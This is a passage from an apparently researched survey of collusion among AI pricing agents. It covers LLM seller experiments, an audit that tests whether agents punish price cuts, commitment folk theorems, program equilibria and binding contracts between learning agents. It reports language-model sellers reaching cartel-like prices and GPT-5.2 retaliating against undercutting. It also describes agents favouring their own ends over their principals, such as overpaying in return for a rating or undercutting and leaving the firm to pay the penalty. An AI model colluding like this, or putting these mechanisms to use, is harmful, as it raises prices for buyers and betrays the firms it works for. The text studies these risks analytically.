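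Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than either model alone, while a market with one seller of each kind averaged 0.02. Lee traces much of the difference to opening prices. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling, so markets that started higher tended to end higher. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers kept their prices at 3.00 throughout, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. The differences between individual mixtures are uncertain because most are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

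In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini raised the price, but DeepSeek charged about six cents less and took a larger share of the profit. After round 30, a Gemini seller cut its price only 22% of the time after a rival undercut it, and a Claude seller only 18%. This is a weak deterrent, so it is unclear whether these sellers were enforcing the high prices.

### Testing for punishment

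Records of ordinary trading cannot establish whether agents keep prices high by punishing price cuts, because they seldom show what would have happened if one agent had undercut the others. A seller that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price when a rival does, to keep some of its customers. Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less, which they took as consistent with punishment, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a language model instructed to consider only the current round.

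Tran and Yu therefore built an audit that tests how a rival responds when a seller cuts its price. They pause a running market and copy everything in it, including the sellers' histories, their notes, and the random numbers that will shape their future answers. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let both markets continue. The original shows what the rival would have done without the cut, so any difference between the two markets must come from the cut or from small inconsistencies in how the models run.

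Suppose both sellers were charging 1.81 and the audit forces one down to 1.63 in a copy of the market. If the rival charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which is a response of 1. A seller that only maximises its current profit would have a response of 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. The audit tests for a larger response. It also compares the price-cutting seller's profits in the two markets over the next several rounds, because punishment can hold a cartel together only if it makes such cuts unprofitable.

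Tran and Yu checked whether the audit finds punishment where there is none or misses it where it exists. They ran it on placebos, such as sellers told to care only about the current round, which have no reason to collude. They also multiplied all amounts of money by ten. A seller that sets prices according to the market should then multiply its prices by ten as well, whereas one that tends to pick certain numbers will look more collusive than before, or less. Finally, they ran the audit on known punishers, and it detected both the Q-learners and a language model told to punish price cuts.

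The table gives some of the results, with profits on the same scale as Lee's.

| Sellers | Profit | Rival's response to a cut | Effect on the cheat | Punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 | Loses | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | −0.21 | 0.09 | Gains | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a copycat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Gains | No |
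| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | 0.96 | 1.00 | Loses | Yes, in some runs |

Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and their average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. The sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and in two of them prices were still falling at round 100. Several of the other models also wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated, so what the models wrote was a poor guide to what they did. The other eight were open-weight models, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2, so finding punishment in only one of nine is weak evidence about the best models now available.

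The last two rows show that profits alone don't indicate whether sellers would punish a price cut. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned more, to train copies of a very small model, each against one of two scripted rivals. One rival, the copycat, repeated the model's last price, so the model learned to keep its own price high. The other, the cheat, kept undercutting the model, which learned to match the cuts. When Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the pair trained against the copycat, a seller could increase its profit by cutting its price by 10%, because its partner would not react. In the pair trained against the cheat, the partner matched the cut, so the seller that made it earned less.

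This enforcement was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and even in the pairs from those runs, a price cut of up to 5% was still profitable. The model also only matched the scripted cheat's price cuts, when a price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten rounds and earned it more. It tried a price war at most 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers, too rarely to learn from it. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars into the training, the model learned to wage them, though mostly in situations like those where it had practised.

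The audit needs a market that an investigator can copy, which rules out most real ones. It also tests only price cuts lasting one round, so it could miss sellers that wait for repeated cheating before responding. Within those limits, it is a much better test of enforcement than prices or profits.

### High prices without threats

If sellers aren't punishing each other, the simplest explanation for high prices is that a seller stops looking for a better price too early. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute apparent collusion between Q-learners to poor exploration rather than sophistication.

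Sellers that experiment can also draw the wrong conclusion if their prices move together, as happened to some of Wu and Zeevi's sellers. In Calvano's market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains if it cuts alone, but if both sellers cut to 1.66 in the same round, each seller's profit falls from 0.34 to 0.29. Hansen and colleagues found that experiments can become synchronized in this way when profits contain little random noise, and that prices then end up above the competitive level. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a related finding by Banchio and Mantegazza, who call it spontaneous coupling.

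High prices do not always result from a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a market where one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which learns to do at least as well on average as the best single price would have done. The paper proves that a second seller can earn a fixed share of monopoly revenue without reacting to the learner's prices, and that the learner earns a share too. If the learner uses a somewhat stronger algorithm, the two sellers' strategies can be in equilibrium.

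In Calvano's market, a seller that never reacts to its rival can raise prices. If one seller fixes its price permanently at 1.65, the other's most profitable price is about 1.55, compared with 1.47 under competition. The first seller then earns 0.237 and the second 0.299, both more than the competitive 0.223. The second seller would choose 1.55 even for a single round, so its price does not depend on fear of retaliation. The first could briefly earn more by dropping to 1.51, but its rival would then learn to charge less too. As in Lee's mixed markets, the seller that leads gains less than the one that follows.

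Hartline requires both sides to be complicit in collusion, so high prices are non-competitive but not collusive when one of the two sellers is competing as hard as it can. Buyers pay more in both cases, but the remedies differ. Removing the sellers' ability to retaliate would not help here, because neither seller is retaliating.

### Does better AI make collusion normal?

Maymin makes the much broader claim that markets stay competitive only because firms lack the computing power to collude, and that AI is removing this limit. The argument depends on an open question in computer science, known as P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

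In Maymin's model, firms see one another's prices and sales but not the underlying state of demand. If a collusive plan sets different prices for different states, a rival that sets an unexpected price may be cheating, or may be following the plan in a state the others have not recognised. With n independent yes-or-no influences on demand, there are 2ⁿ possible states, and Maymin proves that deciding whether any of them fits the data is NP-hard. If P = NP, firms can detect cheating quickly, so sufficiently patient firms can sustain the monopoly price. If P ≠ NP, he argues, cheating goes unnoticed and prices fall to the competitive level. He expects AI to let firms solve increasingly large cases, even though it does not change whether P equals NP, and so to move markets one by one from competition to collusion.

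Better monitoring does help a cartel, as Stigler implied when he called secret price-cutting a cartel's main difficulty, but Maymin's theorem does not establish the rest of his claim. Its second half assumes both that P ≠ NP and that the hard cases are the ones that arise in the market, which Maymin argues for but does not fully prove. The first half shows only that collusion would be possible, because pricing low in every round would still be an equilibrium however much computing power the firms had.

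Firms in Maymin's model could also collude more simply, by choosing one list of prices and keeping to it whatever happens to demand. Since each firm sees the others' prices, it could spot any cut without working out the state of demand. Maymin defines the collusive outcome as a single list of this kind. He replies that complex markets may have no obvious price to settle on, which is a reasonable point, but it concerns finding a price rather than detecting cheating.

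The experiments support the same conclusion. In nearly all of them, sellers could see every price their rivals charged, so they could detect a cut without difficult calculations. Five sellers still failed to settle on a price, and most prompted models did not punish a cut they could see. Computing power may matter more where firms give secret discounts, because a program that infers them from sales data raises ρ and so lowers the patience that collusion requires. That would make collusion easier in some markets without making it normal.

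### What tacit collusion lacks

Sellers that rely only on each other's reactions have to find a price that suits them all. In the experiments, some groups never agree on one, while others get stuck far above the monopoly price. Signing a binding contract would settle the price, because the contract has to name one.

A contract could also punish undercutting, which most language models failed to do. In Calvano's market, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price gains at most about 0.07 in a round with two sellers, 0.15 with four and 0.17 with five. An automatic fine larger than these gains would work like the earlier fine of 5, and would deter even the impatient seller that pulled prices down to 1.62. The sellers would not have to learn to start price wars by trial and error or give up their own profits to fight them.

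The fine works only if somebody notices the price cut, so a seller that cannot see its rivals' prices would need a shared record of transactions. In Lee's markets, the seller that kept prices up earned less than the sellers that followed it, and a contract could help by making the followers compensate the leader. Agents that can talk could propose these arrangements to each other, but talking alone would not bind them.

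## Conditional commitments and why they serve cartels as well as cooperation

A binding promise can hurt the seller that makes it. If seller A in the two-seller example binds itself to the high price while seller B stays free, B prices low and earns 14, and A earns 2. A would do better with a conditional commitment, a binding promise whose terms depend on the other side's commitment. A could promise to price high if B makes the same promise, and low otherwise.

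Promises that depend on each other can contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise an item for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If each shop instead promises to match the other's price, any shared price satisfies both promises, so the promises don't determine what the shops will charge. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting price. Each shop would then undercut the other's advertised $500, and both would charge $450.

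### The commitment folk theorem

In their model, a device is anything that acts for a player, such as a lawyer, a contract or a program. Each device has a response function that gives its action against every device the other side might choose. A device space lists the devices available to each player and their response functions. Choosing a device is then itself a game, and a player that switches devices has to expect the rival's device to respond to the switch.

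A device space is voluntary if each player can decline to commit and pick an action directly. The other player's device can respond to the refusal, but not to the action the uncommitted player picks.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. The couple's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so the example also applies to the two sellers if agents replace the lawyers. A tough agent always prices low, and a flexible agent prices high only against another flexible agent. The table shows what seller A earns.

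| Seller A's choice | B: flexible agent | B: tough agent | B: high price, uncommitted | B: low price, uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible agent | 10 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Tough agent | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| High price, uncommitted | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Low price, uncommitted | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

A flexible agent earns A at least as much as any alternative, whatever B chooses, and it earns 10 instead of 6 against another flexible agent. If both sellers choose flexible agents, both price high in a single round. Grim trigger needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 because the punishment came after the undercutting. Here, a seller that wants to undercut has to choose a different device, and its rival's device responds before anyone buys. The arrangement therefore works even if the sellers don't care about the future, and it requires no deposit and no payment between the sellers.

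The general result depends on each player's guaranteed minimum, which is the most it can be sure of earning when the other player tries to hold it down:

vᵢ = the minimum, over the other player's strategies, of the maximum that player i can earn in reply.

A can earn 14 if B prices high and 6 if B prices low. B can therefore hold A down to 6 but no lower, and A can do the same to B. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some combination of actions produces it, including combinations the players choose by lot. Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a voluntary device space in which the players can reach any feasible pair in equilibrium, as long as it gives both of them at least their guaranteed minimum. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

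The two sellers can attain 10 each in one round because that outcome is feasible and exceeds the minimum of 6. They can also attain an unequal split in which A averages 12 and B averages 6. To do this, they draw lots so that half the time both price high, and the other half A prices low while B prices high.

The proof includes a way to draw lots without a referee. Each device specifies a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback price. If both devices specify the same plan, they add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Under the unequal plan, both sellers could price high if the result is at most 0.5. A seller that picks its number at random can be sure its rival has not biased the draw. If the plans differ, both sellers charge their fallback price, which is the low one.

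Drawing lots is useful when only one seller can win. In another of the paper's games, two players earn 2 each if both fight. If only one gives way, the one that gives way gets nothing and the other gets 10. Two firms bidding for a single contract could face similar payoffs. If they drew lots to decide who gives way, they would average 5 each, without needing a second contract to take turns on.

### Why the theorem does not protect buyers

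Each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum because it can always reject the deal and play for itself. The buyers in the two-seller example lack this protection because they have no move in the game. Their purchases determine what the sellers earn at each price, but they choose no device, and no seller's device responds to them. The theorem therefore guarantees them no minimum, and an outcome can be an equilibrium however much it harms them.

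The buyers get 8 when both sellers price high. Changing that figure to 0 or 20 would not change the sellers' payoff table, so the set of equilibria would stay the same. The theorem therefore applies equally to the cartel and to the honest joint project.

An earlier draft of the paper had the title *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. "Voluntary" and "efficiency" refer only to the players. The sellers enter their deal voluntarily, and it is efficient for them because neither could earn more without the other earning less. Yet it lowers the total for everyone from 32 to 28. A principal whose agent pursues its own ends may be as exposed as the buyers, because the agents, not the principals, are then the players.

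### Price-matching promises

Shops made conditional commitments long before AI agents existed, by promising to match any competitor's price. Suppose two sellers each post a price and promise to match the other's if it is lower. Each earns 10 if both post the high price, but only 6 if either posts the low price, because both then sell at that price. Posting low wins no customers from the rival, so a seller never loses by posting high. Kalai and colleagues credit Kalai and Satterthwaite (1986) and Steven Salop with showing that such promises make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, whatever the others do.

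Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, points out that the promise also helps sellers reach the high price. A seller that raises its price first would normally lose customers until its rival followed. If it has promised to match the rival's price, those customers stay and pay the lower price, so the rival gains nothing by delaying its own increase.

Salop argues that buyers accept such clauses because each buyer values the insurance against paying too much, while the harm from higher prices falls mostly on other buyers. Buyers even help to monitor the sellers. Under one common clause, a customer with a better offer has to show it to its current supplier, which can then match the offer or let the customer go. The supplier thus learns about discounts that its rival meant to keep secret. Courts will enforce the promise because it is part of an ordinary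 sales contract.

A related clause promises a customer a refund if the seller later charges someone else less. Every price cut then costs the seller money on past sales. In Salop's numerical example, when one seller adopts the clause, its own profit rises from 70 to 80 and its rival's rises from 70 to 130. Salop says these clauses can also make markets work better, but does not try to weigh the benefits against the harm.

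### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Each of the two sellers could submit a program that sets a high price if the rival's program is identical to its own, and a low price otherwise. If both submit this program, they both price high and earn 10 each. If only one does, the other seller faces a low price from its rival and earns at most 6. The programs compare each other as text, so neither has to work out what the other will do, which removes the circularity.

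The method extends to other games and to more players. The shared program lists what each player should do and how the rest should respond if one player submits a different program. However, Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, so they cannot draw lots together. The two bidders in the earlier example could average at most 3.125 each, compared with 5 if they drew lots.

The programs must match exactly, so one extra comment in the code would make two otherwise identical programs price low. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does. Such programs respond the same way to any two rivals that behave alike, even if their code differs. Exact matching may be a smaller obstacle for sellers that license the same pricing software.

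Conditional programs could also help a cartel whose members don't know each other's costs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the folk theorem to players with private information. The players use devices that reveal verifiable information only to devices that will do the same, and withhold it from anyone who deviates. Two sellers could use such devices to adjust a price agreement as their costs change. DiGiovanni and Clifton described these abilities as beyond the systems of 2023. Reading a language model's code still isn't enough to predict what the model will do, but a seller could let a short, readable program set the price and use the language model for everything else.

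### Delegates and slow software

A seller can also commit itself through how it pays its agent. Suppose each seller publishes a contract that gives its agent a full bonus if the seller earns exactly 10, half the bonus if it earns exactly 6, and nothing otherwise. An agent that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 14 for its seller but loses its bonus. An agent whose rival prices low does best by pricing low too. Each agent therefore wants to match the other, and both do best at the high price. If B goes back to paying its agent a share of profit, that agent will price low, A's agent will expect this and do the same, and B will earn 6 instead of 10.

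In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove a stronger result for contracts that everyone can see. Such contracts can make an outcome that is efficient for the players the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible. Kalai and colleagues note that the result holds only for a special class of games and only for outcomes that improve on an ordinary equilibrium. The cartel price meets the second condition because both sellers prefer 10 to 6.

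Pricing software can bind its owner without a contract. Firms usually revise the program less often than it changes prices, so a firm is stuck with its rule between revisions. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) uses hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed prices daily and two weekly. The two fastest reacted to the weekly retailers' price changes within about two or three days. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

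Brown and MacKay argue that a slow retailer expects its rival's software to respond to any price it sets, so a price cut would win it few customers. It therefore charges more, and the fast retailer can raise its own price while remaining cheaper. In a simulation fitted to the data, average prices were 5% higher and profits 10% higher than if all five had set prices at the same moment. Differences between the retailers' customers might account for some of the observed price gap. If every seller commits to software that reacts to its rivals, simple rules can sustain even the monopoly price without rewards and punishments.

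One seller's commitment may be enough to keep prices high. Suppose B's software instantly matches A's price and B can't change the rule. A then earns 6 if it prices low and 10 if it prices high, so it prices high even if it cares only about today's profit. Without the commitment, B would undercut A and earn 14. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, find that with instant matching, the collusive outcome is the only equilibrium. With other rules, the fast seller can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit while buyers end up worse off than under a cartel. Brown and MacKay call this coercion because the slower seller is only making the best of its position.

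### Objections to the argument

The folk theorem shows which outcomes sellers could sustain but doesn't predict which one they will choose. Two tough agents are also in equilibrium, because neither seller gains by switching alone. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a deal takes effect only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two would probably fail without talking but succeed after a non-binding conversation. Such talk can therefore help sellers choose a commitment device.

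The seriousness of this objection depends on which commitment devices are available. In the table, a flexible agent never does worse than the alternatives, so a sensible seller has a good reason to choose it. Matching promises also never do worse than the alternatives, and some observable contracts leave only one equilibrium. The prediction of high prices is much stronger in these cases than in the general theorem, which allows almost any outcome.

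Commitments also have to be observable. Otherwise, a seller could show its rival a flexible program and run a different one, or publish one contract with its agent and secretly sign another. Economists disagree about how much secrecy matters. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Katz and Shapiro that unobserved delegation cannot really change the outcome, and a 1993 reply by Fershtman and Kalai that it sometimes can. Public promises such as price matching avoid this problem, but they are also visible to competition authorities.

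A commitment may work even if the rival never sees it. In one version of Brown and MacKay's coercion model, the slower seller observes only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price by trial and error. The faster seller's software cuts its price whenever the slower seller does, so the slower seller learns that price cuts win few customers. It ends up charging more than the competitive price without knowing that the software exists.

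Careless commitments can fail even when everyone can see them. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices based on each other's. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other charged 1.270589 times. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the price of a book about flies reached nearly $24 million. Sellers can avoid this by responding to posted prices or by naming the price they want, so the need for clear terms is only a minor obstacle to a cartel.

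Perhaps the strongest objection is that outsiders can make commitments too. A new seller might promise low prices to anyone who switches. But the incumbents' commitments may discourage it from entering. Salop notes that an established firm may have no reason to fight a newcomer after it enters, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. A promise to match any offer makes the threat credible because it obliges the firm to match the newcomer's price even at a loss.

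Suppose instead that the buyers join the game as a single player that can refuse to buy. This strengthens their position by lowering the sellers' guaranteed minimum from 6 to 0. The sellers can still hold the buyers to 8 by pricing high, so 8 is the buyers' guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues say their method extends to more than two players, as long as those punishing a deviation can coordinate. The cartel outcome therefore remains one of the possible equilibria, because it gives every player at least its minimum.

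To get more than 8, the buyers would have to commit to a boycott before the sellers bind themselves to the high price. But buyers who boycott give up the gain they would still make at the high price, so each would prefer to leave the boycotting to others. They would need their own commitment device, and thousands of buyers with little at stake will find it harder to agree on one than two sellers will.

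## Binding contracts between learning agents

Contracts that include payments allow a more specific prediction than the commitment folk theorem does. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proves that agents able to sign such contracts will reach whatever outcome gives them the largest total reward. This is desirable in the problems the paper studies, such as pollution and the overuse of shared resources, but the two sellers get their largest total reward by acting as a cartel.

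### A contract made of payments

Christoffersen and colleagues start from a game played over many rounds. In each round, the current state of the world, s, and the actions of all the agents, a, determine each agent's reward Rᵢ(s, a) and the next state. A contract is a rule θ that fixes how much each agent receives or pays in every state for every combination of actions. It only moves reward between the agents, so

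θ₁(s, a) + θ₂(s, a) + … + θₙ(s, a) = 0,

and an agent under contract earns Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a).

Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. If they all accept, it binds everyone for the whole game. If anyone refuses, they play the original game without the contract's payments. Christoffersen and colleagues call this extra stage a contracting augmentation.

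In the two-seller example, suppose the sellers sign a contract under which a seller that prices low pays the other 5. If both price low, the payments cancel. The contract deters undercutting just as the earlier fine of 5 did, but the money now goes to the rival. A seller whose rival prices low therefore earns 2 + 5 = 7 by staying high, compared with 6 by also pricing low. The high price is again each seller's best choice whatever the other does, and any payment above 4 would have the same effect. Signing raises each seller's earnings from 6 to 10, and if both choose sensibly, neither ever has to pay.

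The contract works because it binds both sellers or neither. If each seller could decide separately whether to commit to the same payment, each would do better not to, whatever the other did, and the sellers would face another prisoner's dilemma over whether to commit. Other one-sided promises of payment don't solve the problem either. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Jackson and Wilkie that such promises cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

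### Why the agents reach the largest total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can choose from a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes their total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches, so agents cannot rely on threats they would not carry out.

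The proof rests on the proposer's self-interest. Let W be the largest total, and let vⱼ be what agent j would earn if there were no contract. The proposer can write a contract that requires the plan producing W, makes any departure from it too expensive to be worthwhile, and adds payments that leave each of the others with just over vⱼ. They accept, because refusing would leave them with vⱼ. The proposer keeps almost

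W − Σⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum covers everyone else. It cannot get more than this, because payments don't create reward and nobody will accept less than it could earn by refusing. Now suppose the agents were heading for a total smaller than W. The proposer could gain by offering this contract instead, so that situation cannot be an equilibrium.

For the two sellers, W is 20 and B's fallback is 6, so A can keep 14 if it makes the proposal. Under one contract that achieves this, B pays A 4 if both price high and 9 if B undercuts, and A pays B 5 if A undercuts. The table lists A's earnings first, then B's.

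| Prices | No contract | Either pays 5 for pricing low | A's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A low, B high | 14, 2 | 9, 7 | 9, 7 |
| A high, B low | 2, 14 | 7, 9 | 11, 5 |
| Both high | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 14, 6 |

Under A's proposal, pricing high is still each seller's best choice whatever the other does. B still earns 6, and A takes the whole gain of 8, though A might offer B slightly more to make sure it signs. If B made the proposal, the positions would be reversed, and if they drew lots to decide who proposes, each could expect 10. The buyers get 8 however the sellers divide the money.

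Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this unfairness. They also give an example in which the theorem fails because two agents can make proposals. This may reassure buyers somewhat, since real sellers rarely agree in advance that only one of them may make an offer. But the example shows only what can go wrong for the sellers, and two sellers who both see a gain of 8 have good reason to keep negotiating.

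### What a contract has to observe

A contract can penalise a departure from the plan only if its conditions can identify that departure. This requirement, which Christoffersen and colleagues call detectability, is easy to meet when prices are public. If an undercut is detected only with probability ρ, the expected payment has to exceed 4, so the payment has to exceed 4/ρ, or 16 at ρ = 0.25. Grim trigger needed a discount factor of at least 0.8 at the same detection rate, whereas the contract works even for sellers who place no value on future profits. However, a successful undercutter earns only 14 in the round, so it would need another source of money for the rest of the payment.

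The contract doesn't have to mention prices. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agreements in which agents simply give each other a share of their future rewards. Suppose each seller keeps a fraction s of its own profit and passes the rest to its rival. If B prices high, A gets 10 by pricing high, and by pricing low it gets

14s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 12s.

Pricing high is at least as good for A as pricing low when s is no more than 2/3, whatever B charges. Two sellers that exchange slightly more than a third of their profits will therefore both price high. Such a contract requires only a reliable record of profits, and an outsider could easily mistake it for an ordinary joint venture. It is less practical in larger groups, where participants may have to give away almost everything they earn, according to Willis and colleagues.

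### Optimal for whom

The total in the theorem covers only the agents in the game, who are also the ones who sign. With the buyers left out, the high price is optimal because it gives the sellers a total of 20, rather than 12 or 16. If the buyers also had to accept the contract, the totals would be 32 when both sellers price low, 31 when one does, and 28 when neither does. The jointly best outcome would then be the competitive one, and the same theorem would predict low prices.

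Low prices don't guarantee that the buyers keep their 20. If the parties simply compete when talks fail, the sellers already earn 6 each and the buyers 20, so nobody needs a contract. But the sellers might be able to sign their own contract when talks with the buyers fail, which would give them 10 each and leave the buyers 8. To get the low price, the buyers would then have to pay each seller at least 4, leaving themselves no more than 12. If seller A made the offer, it could give B 10 and the buyers 8, and keep 14 for itself. This would recover the 4 that the cartel wastes, but the buyers would be no better off than under the cartel. Having a say in the contract is therefore worth much less to the buyers than a rule against the sellers' private contract.

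### Whose reward the payments move

In a simulation, reward is a number, and a contract subtracts an amount from one agent's reward and adds it to another's. Willis and colleagues say their method needs a common currency that all players value equally. Tewolde and colleagues warn that such transfers are often impossible, for example when an item is worth more to its owner than to anyone who might receive it.

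An agent that works for a firm will usually pay penalties with the firm's money. If it cares only about the firm's profit, the penalty of 5 deters it as it would deter the firm, and the contract maximises the principals' joint profit, as in the loyal cartel. If the firm scores the agent on sales volume, the agent may sign the contract, undercut anyway and leave the firm to pay the penalty. The contract then fails to keep the price up, and one of the firms loses money because of it.

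The opposite problem arises when an agent values something that its principal does not. One example is the purchasing agent described earlier, which pays 70 instead of 60 in return for a high rating. If the agent values the rating as much as 15 of its principal's money, and the rating costs the seller's side nothing, then the agent gains 5 by its own values and the seller gains 10. The deal therefore raises the total that the agents care about by 15. The principals' combined money is unchanged, but 10 of it has moved from the buyer to the seller. A contract that is optimal for these agents would include the overpayment. Such a contract would also be harder to uncover than a cartel's payments, because the rating never appears in either firm's accounts.

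### From trained agents to language models

Proving that a good contract exists doesn't help agents find it. The agents in the 2022 paper learned by trial and error, and they could not judge a contract before they knew how everyone would behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained them in two stages, a method they named MOCA (multi-objective contract augmentation learning). They first had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts, then froze the agents' behaviour in the game while the agents learned which contracts to propose and accept. The journal version (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) lists tests ranging from single-move games to simulated traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Contracts raised the agents' total reward, but the agents needed fresh training for each game.

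Language models can read a contract in a game they have never played. *FRP-38*, a project by Flashbots, a research organisation that works on blockchain markets, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The experimenters fixed the contract terms for each game, and the models chose the size of the payment and voted on it.

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a story about two coconut shops that sign a price agreement, which the local court will enforce. Unusually, the shops do best together when both price low, earning 20 each. A shop that prices high while the other prices low earns 30 and leaves its rival with nothing. In the published transcript, GPT-4 proposes a penalty of 15 for pricing high and considers only the shops' profits. If the words "high" and "low" were swapped, the same reasoning would set up a cartel. GPT-4 also decides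 to price low even if the other shop rejects the contract, after misreading which price earns the 30, so this transcript is poor evidence that the contract changed its choice.

Yan and colleagues report that contracts tripled the total reward in the prisoner's dilemma, from 20 to 60. The published payoffs allow at most 40, so the 60 must come from another version of the game or be a mistake. In a game about contributing to a public fund, total reward rose by 40%, and in most runs everyone contributed in full. The hardest test was Harvest, in which four agents collect apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The contract made agents that picked apples in sparse areas give some of their reward to the others. Total reward rose by about 33% over five runs, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13.

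In Harvest, the agents used contracts to discourage others from picking near them, and spread out so that each had its own patch. This helped the apples regrow, but sellers in a market who divided customers this way would be forming a cartel. The agents also made bad deals. According to Flashbots, GPT-4 sometimes agreed to contracts that restricted picking, then picked the apples and paid the penalty. GPT-3 and Claude rejected contracts more often. Giving agents more freedom over the terms made them perform worse, although in theory a wider choice of contracts should help.

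### Agents that negotiate their own terms

Later models handle that freedom better. Tewolde and colleagues had every player draft a contract and vote on the drafts, and the winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the drafts made cooperation a best choice whatever the other player did, and in a public goods game 94% did. One good draft was often enough for the whole group, so a cartel might need only one member whose agent can write a sound contract.

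The gains were uneven. On a scale where 1 is what a player earns if everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so the difference reflects generosity as well as hard bargaining.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026) uses a test called CT-Bench to study more closely how models negotiate. Two players cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. A player can promise to supply chips for some of its partner's later steps, but it can break the promise. Without contracts, players broke about a third of these promises.

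The experimenters then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, in one of three forms:

- In a coded tile contract, the players list the squares that each will pay for, and a program makes the payments. A player that cannot pay scores zero.
- A plain-language tile contract covers the same kind of promise, but another language model reads the negotiation at each move and decides whether the promise applies.
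- A points contract commits a player to hand over up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

Six models each played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. The table gives their average results, with the joint reward as a share of the maximum.

| Contract | Joint reward | Both players reached the goal | Contracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | n/a |
| Coded tile contract | 89% | 79% | 80% |
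| Plain-language tile contract | 75% | 57% | 87% |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 92% |

Only the coded tile contract made a clear difference. The plain-language version failed even though the model acting as judge made just 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves. Players seemed to assume that the contract covered everything they needed, and stopped making the extra trades that would have got them to the goal. In a version of the game where players swapped chips on the spot, even the coded tile contract raised the joint reward only from 81% to 84%, presumably because there were fewer promises to break.

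Contracts helped most with an unreliable partner. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises when it played against itself. On boards where both players needed help, GPT-4.1 moved first against Qwen-3-30B and scored nothing without a contract, but averaged 54 points with a coded tile contract. Contracts could similarly protect a cartel from its least trustworthy member.

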